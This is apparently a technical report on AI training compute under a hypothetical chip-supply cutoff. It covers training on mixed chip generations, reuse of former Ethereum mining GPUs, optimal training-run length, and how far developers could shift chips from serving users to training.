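Decoupled DiLoCo would need much less construction. It could probably use existing fibre, and most of the work would be software and testing. A company that already trains across its own sites might be ready within months. Rival companies training together would first have to agree on who controls the run and make their different chips and software work together. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning could begin soonest, because it needs neither new fibre nor close coordination between sites.

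## Can older chips and former mining GPUs take part in frontier training?

Older data-centre chips can contribute to a frontier training run if the developer gives them work that suits their speed and memory. Most former mining GPUs cannot, and all of them together would add only about 1% to the world's AI computing power. Chips more than two years old make up just 12% of the installed stock, so after a cutoff, the ability to combine recent chips of different types would matter more than the ability to use older ones.

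### What an old chip lacks

The table compares four generations of Nvidia's main data-centre chip.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 0.9 | 1.6–2.0 | 3.35 | 8 |
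| NVLink speed (GB per second) | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Smallest floating-point format | 16 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| Maximum power | 300 W | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| 16-bit speed per watt (trillion FLOP per second) | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 |

The figures in the V100 column come from an NVIDIA data sheet (2019). NVIDIA advertises twice the 16-bit speed shown here for the H100, but that speed requires half of the numbers in some matrices to be zero, which is rare in training.

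An old chip has enough memory bandwidth for its speed. The V100 can read one byte from memory for every 140 FLOP it performs, while the H100 can read one for every 300. But matching a single H100 takes about eight V100s, so the developer has to split the work into eight times as many pieces, and the chips spend more of their time exchanging results.

Small memories also force developers to split the model into smaller pieces. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's records. Before storing intermediate results, a V100 with 16 GB can therefore hold at most a billion parameters, compared with five billion for an H100.

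Older chips lack some of the number formats used in training, which widens the gap in speed. The V100's fast matrix units handle only one 16-bit format, FP16, according to a presentation by NVIDIA (2021). FP16 covers a narrow range of values, so very small gradients become zero unless the developer rescales them. The A100 added BF16, which is less precise but covers a much wider range. The A100 can also work on 8-bit integers, but NVIDIA's data sheet lists no 8-bit floating-point format, the kind that developers now use in training. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 when both use 16 bits, and 6.3 times as fast when the H100 uses 8 bits and the A100 stays at 16.

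Old chips also use more energy for the same work. Per watt, an H100 does about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100 and 3.4 times as much as a V100. This is a good reason to replace old chips when electricity is scarce, but after a cutoff many sites would have spare power, and the extra electricity would be affordable. Eight V100s running all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour use about $1,700 of electricity, compared with $500 for one H100. Both amounts are small next to the over $17,000 a year that an H100 brings in when rented at $2 an hour.

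### The slowest-chip problem

In synchronous training, the slowest chip sets the pace for all the others. If all chips get equal shares of the work,

**speed of the run = number of chips × speed of the slowest chip**

Suppose a developer has 1,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 0.99 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and adds 1,000 A100s. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the peak falls to 0.62 × 10¹⁸, because the H100s are idle most of the time while the A100s finish. The developer would have to add at least 2.2 A100s per H100 to make the combined cluster faster than the H100s alone.

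The simplest remedy is to divide the data unequally. If the H100s process 76% of each batch, both groups finish together and the peak rises to 1.30 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The developer can also split the model into a pipeline and give the faster chips more layers.

*Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits on unequal pipelines. First, models have few layers, so the work can only be divided coarsely. An A100 is about five times as fast as a T4, a small Nvidia chip from 2018, and would need about five times as many layers to stay equally busy. Second, a fast chip can run out of memory before it has enough work. The version of the H100 tested is about three times as fast as an A100 but has less than 20% more memory, so it cannot hold three times as many layers.

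Tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices, is the least suited to mixed hardware because it requires chips to exchange data most often. *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, where each training step needs 350 exchanges for tensor parallelism, 8 for pipeline parallelism and 2 for data parallelism. Developers can keep tensor parallelism within groups of identical chips and use the other methods to connect the groups.

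### Tests of unequal shares

Guo and colleagues' system, Zorse, combines unequal data shares with unequal pipeline stages. It groups GPUs that have fast connections to one another, divides the data within each group and runs a pipeline between groups. To save GPU memory, it cuts each group's layers into smaller stages and keeps only the current stage and the next one on the GPU, storing the rest in the server's ordinary memory. Moving stages between the two slowed training by at most 3%.

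The team trained models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on three clusters:

| Cluster | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 GPUs | H100, A100 | 52–63% |
| 64 GPUs | A100, A10G, V100, T4 | 34–43% |
| 128 GPUs in two regions | A10G, V100, T4 | 15–39% |

On the largest models, Zorse was up to three times as fast as rival systems. It also used each type of GPU about as efficiently as when that type trained alone. The utilisation figures include calculations that the system repeats to save memory, so the useful share is up to a quarter lower. In the two clusters with the oldest chips, utilisation fell as models grew, which is discouraging for frontier training. These clusters were also tiny, and the one with 128 GPUs had a combined peak speed of about ten H100s.

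*TANGRAM* (Tao, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) plans training on mixed clusters, which usually consist of several "islands" of identical chips because companies buy GPUs in bulk. It uses an existing planning program to work out how to train part of a model on each island, then joins the parts into a balanced pipeline. Planning everything at once would be far harder, because a second type of GPU multiplies the number of possible plans for a 512-GPU cluster by about 10¹³, by the team's count. On clusters of 16 to 32 GPUs, Tangram's plans ran up to 2.3 times as fast as those of other planners for mixed hardware.

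In one Tangram experiment, adding eight older V100s with 32 GB each to four A100s cut the time per training step on a 13-billion-parameter model from 32 seconds to 20. That is a 1.6× speed-up, compared with the 1.8× that the chips' combined peak speed would allow. Adding four more V100s, with 16 GB each and slower connections, gave no further gain, although they raised the cluster's peak speed by 22%. Tangram can leave out such chips, and in another test it trained faster after dropping all the T4s.

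### Giving each generation the work it does best

An older chip's disadvantage also depends on the type of calculation. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates the tokens in a text to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In sparse models, the feed-forward part consists of experts. *HeterMoE* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared V100s with the newer A40. The V100 ran experts at about 80% of the A40's speed, but the A40 ran attention 3.7 times as fast as the V100 for texts of 64,000 tokens. The V100 cannot run FlashAttention, a widely used program that reduces memory traffic.

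HeterMoE therefore gives attention to the newer GPUs and most of the experts to the older ones:

1. The system divides each batch into small pieces.
2. The newer GPUs compute attention for the first piece and send the results to the older GPUs.
3. While the older GPUs run the experts on that piece, the newer ones compute attention for the next.
4. If the older GPUs fall behind, the system moves some experts back to the newer ones.

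With HeterMoE, two A40s and two V100s trained at an average of 95% of the speed of four A40s. HeterMoE was also about 18% faster than a perfectly balanced system that did not separate attention from experts.

These results somewhat overstate how useful old chips are, because the A40 is only about 20% faster than the V100 in peak 16-bit arithmetic. The largest test used 12 GPUs, and the largest model had 4.3 billion parameters. The method also needs fast connections, since data passes between the two groups in every layer. When the team rented GPUs with 20-gigabit links, communication took up to 70% of the training time. To continue, they simulated 200-gigabit links by sending less data.

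The best division of work can also depend on which chips are paired. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared the A100 with the H100. The A100 took three to four times as long as the H100 on feed-forward layers but at most 1.9 times as long on attention. A developer combining these two chips might therefore run attention on the A100, though newer attention software written for the H100 could change that.

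### Letting each group run at its own pace

Decoupled DiLoCo avoids most of these balancing problems by having groups of chips train separate copies of a model and merge them without waiting for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a test with eight such groups, called learners, on two types of Google chip, which Douillard identifies as the TPU v6e and TPU v5p. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added random delays to make the test harder.

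| When the system merges updates | Time spent training | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners report | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| As soon as one learner reports | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| After one reports, plus a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

The short wait recovered nearly all the lost quality without leaving any chips idle. However, the model had only 2 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens, which takes less than a millionth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. An 18% difference in speed is also much smaller than the gap between an A100 and an H100. A developer could close that gap by giving each A100 learner about three times as many chips as each H100 learner.

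Old chips could also join for only part of a run. In another test, four learners did half of the training alone and the other half alongside four extra learners. The run took 25% less time, the most the extra chips could have saved. Conventional training gained nothing from the same extra chips, because it lost time adding them and exchanging gradients over slow links.

This approach would fit a frozen stock of chips well. Because companies buy chips in bulk, most data centres could form each learner from a single type. Combining chips from different makers is less certain, because each published test described here used only Nvidia GPUs or only Google TPUs.

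### The GPUs that Ethereum released

A large stock of GPUs lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining. Miners had mostly used GPUs to earn rewards by computing hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints of data. Ethereum replaced this computation with a system that relies on deposits of the currency.

Nobody counted the GPUs, but we can estimate their number from the network's hash rate. Just before the switch, miners computed roughly 870 trillion hashes per second. We assume that GPUs did 750 trillion of these and specialised mining chips did the rest.

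| If every GPU had been a | Hashes per second for each | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 580 (2017) | 30 million | 25 million |
| GeForce RTX 3060 Ti (2020) | 60 million | 12.5 million |
| GeForce RTX 3080 (2020) | 100 million | 7.5 million |

The real fleet was a mixture, so 10 to 20 million GPUs is a reasonable guess. Most were gaming cards, which are much slower than AI chips. An RTX 3080 does about 60 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit training arithmetic, so a fleet of 7.5 million would match about 450,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the H100-equivalents sold by September 2026. It would also use more than seven times as much power as those 450,000 H100s. A fleet made up of either of the other two cards would have been even slower.

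Some miners switched to other currencies at once. The hash rate of Ethereum Classic, a smaller network that GPUs could still mine, rose about fivefold within a day, then fell by around half over the following weeks. The network could not support many more miners because it paid them well under $1 million a day in total, compared with the roughly $20 million Ethereum had been paying. Many owners sold their cards to gamers, adding to a fall in second-hand prices that had begun months earlier. Others left their cards unplugged or sold them for parts. There are no reliable figures for how many cards fell into each group.

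### Three mining companies that moved into AI

CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum mining company called Atlantic Crypto. It was already renting out GPUs for graphics and AI before Ethereum mining ended, but it bought new chips for the most demanding work. The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model it released in February 2022, on 96 A100s that CoreWeave supplied. CoreWeave's old mining cards contributed almost nothing to its later growth. By the end of 2024, it was running more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs, most of them from the Hopper generation.

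Hive, a Canadian company, had better cards than most miners. It owned about 38,000 Nvidia GPUs, many of them workstation models with 16 to 48 GB of memory, and began renting some of them out for AI and other computing. This business brought in about $10 million in the year to March 2025, compared with over $100 million from mining Bitcoin. Hive also started buying H100s in late 2023.

Hut 8, another Canadian miner, bought five conventional data centres in early 2022. After Ethereum mining ended, it said it would move 180 of its Nvidia GPU machines to one of them for AI and graphics work. Its later AI business depended on new chips and access to electricity. In 2024, it launched a rental service with about 1,000 H100s. In December 2025, it signed a 15-year lease worth $7 billion for 245 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Louisiana, which Anthropic will use.

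In all three cases, the companies' sites, power contracts and staff proved more useful than the cards. Bitcoin miners show this even more clearly. Their specialised chips can compute only one type of hash and so could not be reused for AI, yet several miners became important landlords to AI companies. Core Scientific, for example, agreed to convert sites with about 590 megawatts of capacity for CoreWeave.

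Converting a mining site still meant extensive rebuilding. A mining site can be a shed with large fans, and its owner can switch it off when electricity is expensive. AI servers need backup power, fast fibre connections and much better cooling. A mining building costs well under $1 million per megawatt, while an AI data centre costs $10 million or more, excluding chips. Miners could offer a grid connection, which a new site might take years to get, and staff who knew how to run thousands of machines.

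### Why most mining cards cannot train large models

Mining and training place almost opposite demands on a group of GPUs. To mine Ethereum, each card had to hold a file of about 5 GB and read from it at random as fast as possible. Each card worked alone and reported a few bytes when it found an answer. Miners could therefore buy cards with 8 to 12 GB of memory and attach many of them to one cheap computer, each through a connection of about 1 GB per second or less.

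An RTX 3080 with 10 GB of memory can hold about 600 million parameters at 16 bytes each. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 650 of these cards, compared with 81 H100s, and the cards would have to exchange data constantly. Sending 1 GB takes a second over a typical mining connection and about two milliseconds over the H100's NVLink. Moving the cards to computers with full-width slots would raise the speed to only 16 to 32 GB per second, and the RTX 3080 has no NVLink connector.

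Nvidia also sold cards made specifically for mining, and some of these were even harder to reuse. The CMP 170HX contains the same type of chip as the A100, but Nvidia gave it only 8 GB of memory, a very slow connection to the computer and limits on some kinds of arithmetic. Reuse also faced a legal barrier, because the licence for Nvidia's gaming drivers forbids their use in data centres except for blockchain work. A company that moved its cards from mining to AI could lose its right to use the software.

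The cards could still do work that fits on a single GPU. With 4-bit parameters, a 7-billion-parameter language model takes up about 4 GB, so an 8 GB card can run it. Owners could also generate images, render films or fine-tune small models, and marketplaces such as Vast.ai and Salad rent out gaming cards for these purposes. In a shortage, an AI company could free its H100s for training by using these cards for other work, such as running small models that filter training text.

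In 2023, AI companies waited many months for scarce H100s even though used gaming cards were cheap and plentiful, which suggests that mining cards were worth little for large-scale training. After a cutoff, waiting for leading-edge chips would no longer be an option, but the mining cards' memory and connections would be no better.

A cutoff would also prevent mining companies from moving into AI as CoreWeave did. Those that succeeded filled their sites with new accelerators, but after a cutoff, many sites would have power and no accelerators to install. Chip owners would gain more from keeping A100s and large-memory workstation cards they would otherwise have scrapped than from using former mining GPUs.

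## How much longer would it pay to train if chips stopped improving?

At recent rates of progress, the longest training run worth doing lasts about 8.6 months. If chips stopped improving, that would rise only to about 10.9 months, unless algorithms also slowed down. The largest runs with published lengths took around 100 days, so developers could still roughly triple their training compute, once, by using the same chips for longer.

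### The cost of starting early

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, while starting late allows the developer to use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise:

1. Let the run start at time S and end at the deadline T, so that its length is L = T − S.
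2. Let g_H be the growth rate of the computing power that a dollar buys, and g_S the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Both are natural-log rates, so growth of 3× a year is a rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.
3. The developer commits to the chips and algorithms available at S. By the deadline, the run's effective compute is proportional to e^((g_H + g_S) × S) × (T − S).
4. Each moment of delay improves the first factor at the rate g_H + g_S and shrinks the second at the rate 1/L. The best starting time is where the two rates are equal.

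This gives

**best length = 1 / (g_H + g_S)**

With algorithms improving 3× a year, waiting a month makes them almost 10% more efficient. That gain outweighs the lost training time for a two-year run, which loses only 4% by starting a month later, but not for a three-month run, which loses a third.

The 2022 analysis estimated algorithmic progress from image-recognition models, at about 1.7× a year, and concluded that runs would last at most 14 or 15 months. Epoch AI later updated the inputs to 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for the computing power that a dollar buys:

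1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. After a cutoff, g_H would be zero, so the best length would be 1 / 1.10 ≈ 0.91 years, or 10.9 months. That is only 1.27 times as long as without one, because better chips account for a fifth of the combined growth rate. Most of the reason to wait comes from better algorithms, and it would remain after a cutoff.

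A run could also be somewhat shorter or longer than this limit without losing much effective compute. With the same 3× a year and no chip improvement, a run of either 6 or 18 months would reach 86% of the effective compute of a run of the optimal length.

### What the extra months are worth

Stretching a run from 100 to 332 days (10.9 months) multiplies its training compute by 3.3. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier runs grows 5× a year, so this equals about nine months of ordinary growth. Another 3.3× increase would take a three-year run, far beyond the length at which starting later would give a better result.

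The gain in capability is smaller than you would expect from the factor of 3.3. If both runs end on the same day, the longer one starts 232 days earlier and uses algorithms that are half as efficient, so its effective compute is only 1.65 times that of the 100-day run. The table shows the same calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. Its last two columns compare the best run after a cutoff with a 100-day run that ends on the same day.

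| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Best length if chips improve 1.35× a year | Best length if chips stop improving | Training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 17 months | 30 months | 9.0× | 3.7× |
| 2× | 12 months | 17 months | 5.3× | 2.3× |
| 3× | 8.6 months | 10.9 months | 3.3× | 1.65× |
| 10× | 4.6 months | 5.2 months | 1.6× | 1.1× |

The best length for a training run therefore depends far more on the speed of algorithmic progress after the cutoff than on the end of chip improvement. If a shortage of compute for experiments slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5× a year, a run of two and a half years could make sense. If Ho's best guess of 10× a year is right and progress continued at that rate, developers would gain almost nothing by training for longer than they do now.

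### Adding chips to a run already under way

The basic formula assumes that a run keeps the chips it started with, but a developer can save the state of the model and resume training on a larger cluster. Sevilla and colleagues had already considered this for chips alone, and in May 2026 they added a case that also includes better algorithms. With their 2022 growth rates, the best run lasts 10.2 months if the developer can add chips as its budget grows, and 6.5 months if it cannot. Being able to add chips removes one reason to wait, because a run that starts early can still use chips bought later.

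Their equation has to be solved numerically, but it becomes simple when chips stop improving:

**best length = ln(1 + g_I / g_S) / g_I**

Here g_I is the growth rate of the number of chips in the run. After a cutoff, extra chips could come only from shipments already on their way, other owners or other uses. If these doubled the run's chips every year while algorithms improved 3× a year, the best length would be 8.5 months, compared with 10.9 months for a fixed set of chips. The run would be shorter because most of the computing would happen late, so the developer would lose little by skipping the early months. As g_I approaches zero, the best length approaches 1 / g_S, or 10.9 months.

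The same formula applies to a shrinking cluster. If 9% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the best length for a training run would rise only slightly, to 11.4 months.

### How long runs have lasted

Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI found that over that period the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Among large language models that were in the top five by training compute when they came out, it found that training time had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

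However, most of the increase came before 2023. These are some of the lengths that Epoch AI lists:

| Model | Published | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days |
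| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 133 days |

If training time had kept growing 1.4× a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days to train instead of 90. The two longest runs in the table, Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0, used far less compute than the largest models of their time. Their developers had fewer chips and partly made up for it by training longer, as others might have to after a cutoff.

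The training runs known from 2026 were short. Arcee, an American company, trained Trinity Large, a sparse model with 400 billion parameters, in 33 days on what it says were 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs. Its technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that the run would probably have taken two or three months on the older Hopper chips, and that rivals would have moved on to newer models before it finished. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, which has a trillion parameters, on 8,192 GPUs. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, infers from Microsoft's report that the main stage of pretraining took 510 hours, or about three weeks.

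Neither model was among the largest of its time, and the leading developers rarely publish how long they train. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card*, for the reasoning model built on MAI-Base-1, leaves the training time blank. The best hint about a very large run is Elon Musk's remark, cited by the blogger alby13 (2026), that pretraining a Grok model with 10 trillion parameters takes about two months. Most of these figures also leave out reinforcement learning, which may add weeks or months. If the largest runs of late 2026 already last six months in total, extending them to 10.9 months would make them only 1.8 times as long.

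### Do developers really decide this way?

Data on 95 training runs up to 2023 were consistent with most of the model's limits but not with its account of how developers choose. The longest run lasted six months. But the average run used a type of GPU that had been out for two and a half years, which roughly doubled the cost of its computing. Among runs in the same year, longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones, contrary to the model's prediction. Researchers connected with EleutherAI said they gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware, because they could not predict when improvements would come.

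In theory, too, waiting for chips should matter less than the formula implies. New generations arrive only every year or two, so a delay of a few weeks seldom gives access to a better one. A company that buys chips near the deadline can also keep using them afterwards, so it has not wasted its money on a short run.

Sevilla has replied that the argument still gives a believable upper limit of about a year, at least while chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. He thinks that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. After a cutoff, the hardware objections would no longer apply, because there would be no better chips to wait for. The best length for a training run would then depend on algorithms and competition.

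The model also assumes that a developer buys its chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a company that can rent unlimited chips should wait and then use a huge number for a short time. This would still be true if the world's stock of chips stopped growing, as long as the developer could get more of them. Training on three times as many chips for 100 days gives about the same compute as training on the original number for 300 days, and lets the developer use algorithms that are 200 days newer. Training for longer therefore mainly makes sense for a developer that can't get more chips, or whose run is already so large that moving data slows it down.

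### Improving a run while it is under way

The formula treats the algorithms as fixed from the first day, but developers regularly save the state of a run and can change their methods when they resume. If they could add every improvement to a run already under way, nobody would have a reason to wait, and the limit would disappear.

In practice, a developer can adopt some algorithmic improvements during a run but not others. The formula for added chips still applies if the improvements that can be adopted mid-run count towards g_I and the rest count towards g_S. If algorithms improve 3× a year and half of that progress, measured logarithmically, can go into a running model, the best run length after a cutoff rises from 10.9 to 15 months. If two-thirds can, it rises to 18 months. Two-thirds may be realistic for pretraining, since Patel and Han attributed about that share of the gains in their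 experiments to better data, which a developer can switch to at any time.

Changes to a model's structure are harder to adopt midway through training. Microsoft AI (2026) describes several generations of its design before the final MAI-Base-1. Between the second generation and the fourth, efficiency rose 1.69-fold by the company's measure, while the number of experts per layer went from 192 to 512 and the method of assigning tokens to them changed. A half-trained model with 192 experts could not simply switch to the new design. Microsoft did carry over progress in reinforcement learning when it updated the base model, by training the new version on answers from the old one and continuing from there.

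Developers can keep a long training run going by upgrading the system along the way, but starting again can take far less training once the better methods are known. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, for 296 days, the longest run in Epoch AI's list, and repeatedly changed its design and settings during that time. The company then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. This took only 20% as much training and produced a stronger player.

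### Competition and failed runs

Competition pushes developers towards shorter runs. Eight models took the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index between August 2025 and June 2026, or about one every six weeks. A company that had spent those ten months on a single run would have seen its rivals release seven better models. A cutoff would probably slow everyone down, but rivals could go on releasing improved models for as long as they had headroom.

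A company can reduce this problem by releasing versions of a model before training ends. Arcee published a saved state of Trinity Large taken after 10 trillion tokens of training, and Atkins called it one of the best base models in the world. A developer could do the same every few months during a long run, with some extra training to finish each version.

Long runs also give hardware more time to fail, but this has become a minor problem. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues cited Meta, which could not train its OPT model on 128 servers for more than a day or two at a time. Microsoft's 2026 pretraining run on 8,192 GPUs spent 90% of its time on useful work. It lost only 6.5 hours to repeating steps after a failure, because it saved the model's state often.

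Saved states help less when the training recipe is wrong. The developer may find the mistake only after months of training, and every state saved since the mistake contains it. OpenAI's difficulties show how disruptive pretraining problems can be. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from later stages of training. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers need experiments to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long, expensive run.

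A risk of total failure shortens the best run length, just as faster algorithmic progress does. If a run has a 20% chance per year of ending with nothing usable, a failure rate of 0.22 is added to g_S in the formula, and the best length after a cutoff falls from 10.9 to 9.1 months.

### The experiments a long run displaces

Longer training runs leave a developer with less computing power for experiments and customers. Suppose a developer uses half of its chips for one large run every 11 months. A 100-day run would use 15% of its computing power over that period, leaving 85% for other work. A run lasting the full 11 months would use 50%, reducing the computing power left for other work by about two-fifths.

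Epoch AI found in 2026 that final training runs account for only a minority of the computing power that AI developers use for research and development. Experiments are a large part of the total, so cutting them could save a lot of computing power. But developers also use experiments to find better algorithms and catch mistakes before a large run, so cutting them would make long runs riskier. It would also make long runs look better by the formula, but only because a developer that waited would have fewer new algorithms to gain.

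## How much of the installed stock could be moved from serving users to training?

A leading AI developer could probably make its largest training run two to five times as large by taking chips away from customers and experiments. If the run initially used a fifth of the developer's chips, tripling it would halve the capacity left for everything else. The developer would need other companies' chips to go much further, and those companies have so far been willing to rent out their chips but not to pool them.

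### Where the computing power goes

The most detailed breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates, from documents that OpenAI shared with investors, that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. About $500 million of the R&D money went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text written by a model), basic research and unreleased models. These figures include projections for the last quarter and probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

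Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took 12.3% of R&D computing costs at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Denain and Wu warn that spending is not the same as FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail or researchers need time between them, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of cost.

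Since 2024, inference has taken a growing share.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | roughly as much |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion for both | |

The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last row comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed before its planned stock-market listing, as reported by 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic更新招股书*. The total in that row also covers infrastructure, and the research firm Sacra points out that it includes more than the cost of serving customers.

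In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, its $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have required over $10 billion of inference, more than its entire computing bill. Inference spending must therefore have fallen relative to revenue. An even split between inference and R&D is plausible for 2026, but no published data confirm it.

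### How much room the largest run has

If half of a developer's computing goes to R&D and a tenth of that goes to final runs, final runs use 5% of the total. That 5% is an average over a year, and a large run occupies many chips for only part of that time, so the room for growth may be less than the 20-fold increase that 5% implies.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in mid-2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents that year, so it probably had around 200,000 at the time. The run therefore used between a fifth and a half of the fleet. OpenAI could have made the run two to five times as large by using every chip it had, but any further increase would have required training for longer.

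The shares may be similar in late 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic each quadrupled their computing power during the year, OpenAI would have about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 4.8 million. The historical trend implies that the largest training runs would then use 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A 100-day run of that size would occupy 12–18% of either company's fleet with 8-bit numbers, or 25–36% with 16-bit numbers. If the largest runs are closer to 10²⁷ FLOP, these shares would be less than a quarter as large.

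Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and uses 20% of them for its largest run. If it raises that share to s, the run grows by a factor of s / 20%, and the capacity left for everything else shrinks to (100% − s) / 80% of what it was.

| Share used for the run | Chips in the run | Size of the run | Capacity left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 1× | 100% |
| 40% | 400,000 | 2× | 75% |
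| 60% | 600,000 | 3× | 50% |
| 80% | 800,000 | 4× | 25% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 5× | 0% |

Raising a training run's share of a developer's fleet from 20% to 60% triples the run and halves the chips left for everything else. If inference initially uses half of the fleet, experiments and data generation use the remaining 30%. Stopping them completely would make the run only 2.5 times as large, so the developer cannot triple it without also taking some chips from inference.

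### What the chips earn elsewhere

In the example, tripling the run takes 400,000 more chips. Renting them for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.9 billion. But a developer that moves chips from serving customers to training loses the revenue from those customers, which is more than the rent. If half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 went to inference, each dollar spent on inference brought in about $3.40. At that rate, 400,000 chips would bring in around $6.6 billion in 100 days.

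The loss could be smaller, because a developer would turn away its least profitable users first. OpenAI has around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing. According to Sacra, about 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest. Anthropic could drop the smaller customers and keep most of its revenue, but nobody outside the company knows how much computing power that would free.

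A cutoff would affect owners and renters of chips differently. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. If they could no longer buy new chips, they would have a lot of spare cash and could afford to give up some inference revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they would need that revenue to pay rising rents.

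### What companies did in the shortage of 2026

AI companies already had too few chips in 2026, although deliveries were still growing. Li estimated that the world's inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, but demand grew quickly too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI.

CNAS lists five ways for a company to cope with too little computing power: tighter usage limits, higher prices, less R&D, smaller models or a worse product. When Anthropic tightened limits on its Claude models during peak hours, OpenAI promised to double its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A company that moves chips from serving users to training may therefore lose customers to a rival. After a cutoff, rivals would also be short of chips, but a rival that kept its training runs small could still attract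 those customers.

Companies also paid more to get chips quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost much more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). This helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Meta decided to keep some older data centres running for longer because it could not buy new servers fast enough.

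None of this involved a large shift of compute from serving users to training. R&D's share of OpenAI's computing costs fell from nearly three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D budget had almost doubled. Epoch AI thinks market pressure probably kept OpenAI from spending the extra time and compute on scaling up.

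The shortage is only partial evidence of what companies would do in a cutoff, because a company that expects more chips next year can put off a large run. If no new chips were coming, it would find it harder to avoid choosing between serving customers and training.

### Why training and inference should cost about the same

Developers can get the same quality of answers by using more compute for training and less for inference, or the reverse. For example, they can train a small model on more text than usual, which takes more compute in training but less for each answer. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. They can instead save training compute by having a weaker model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best.

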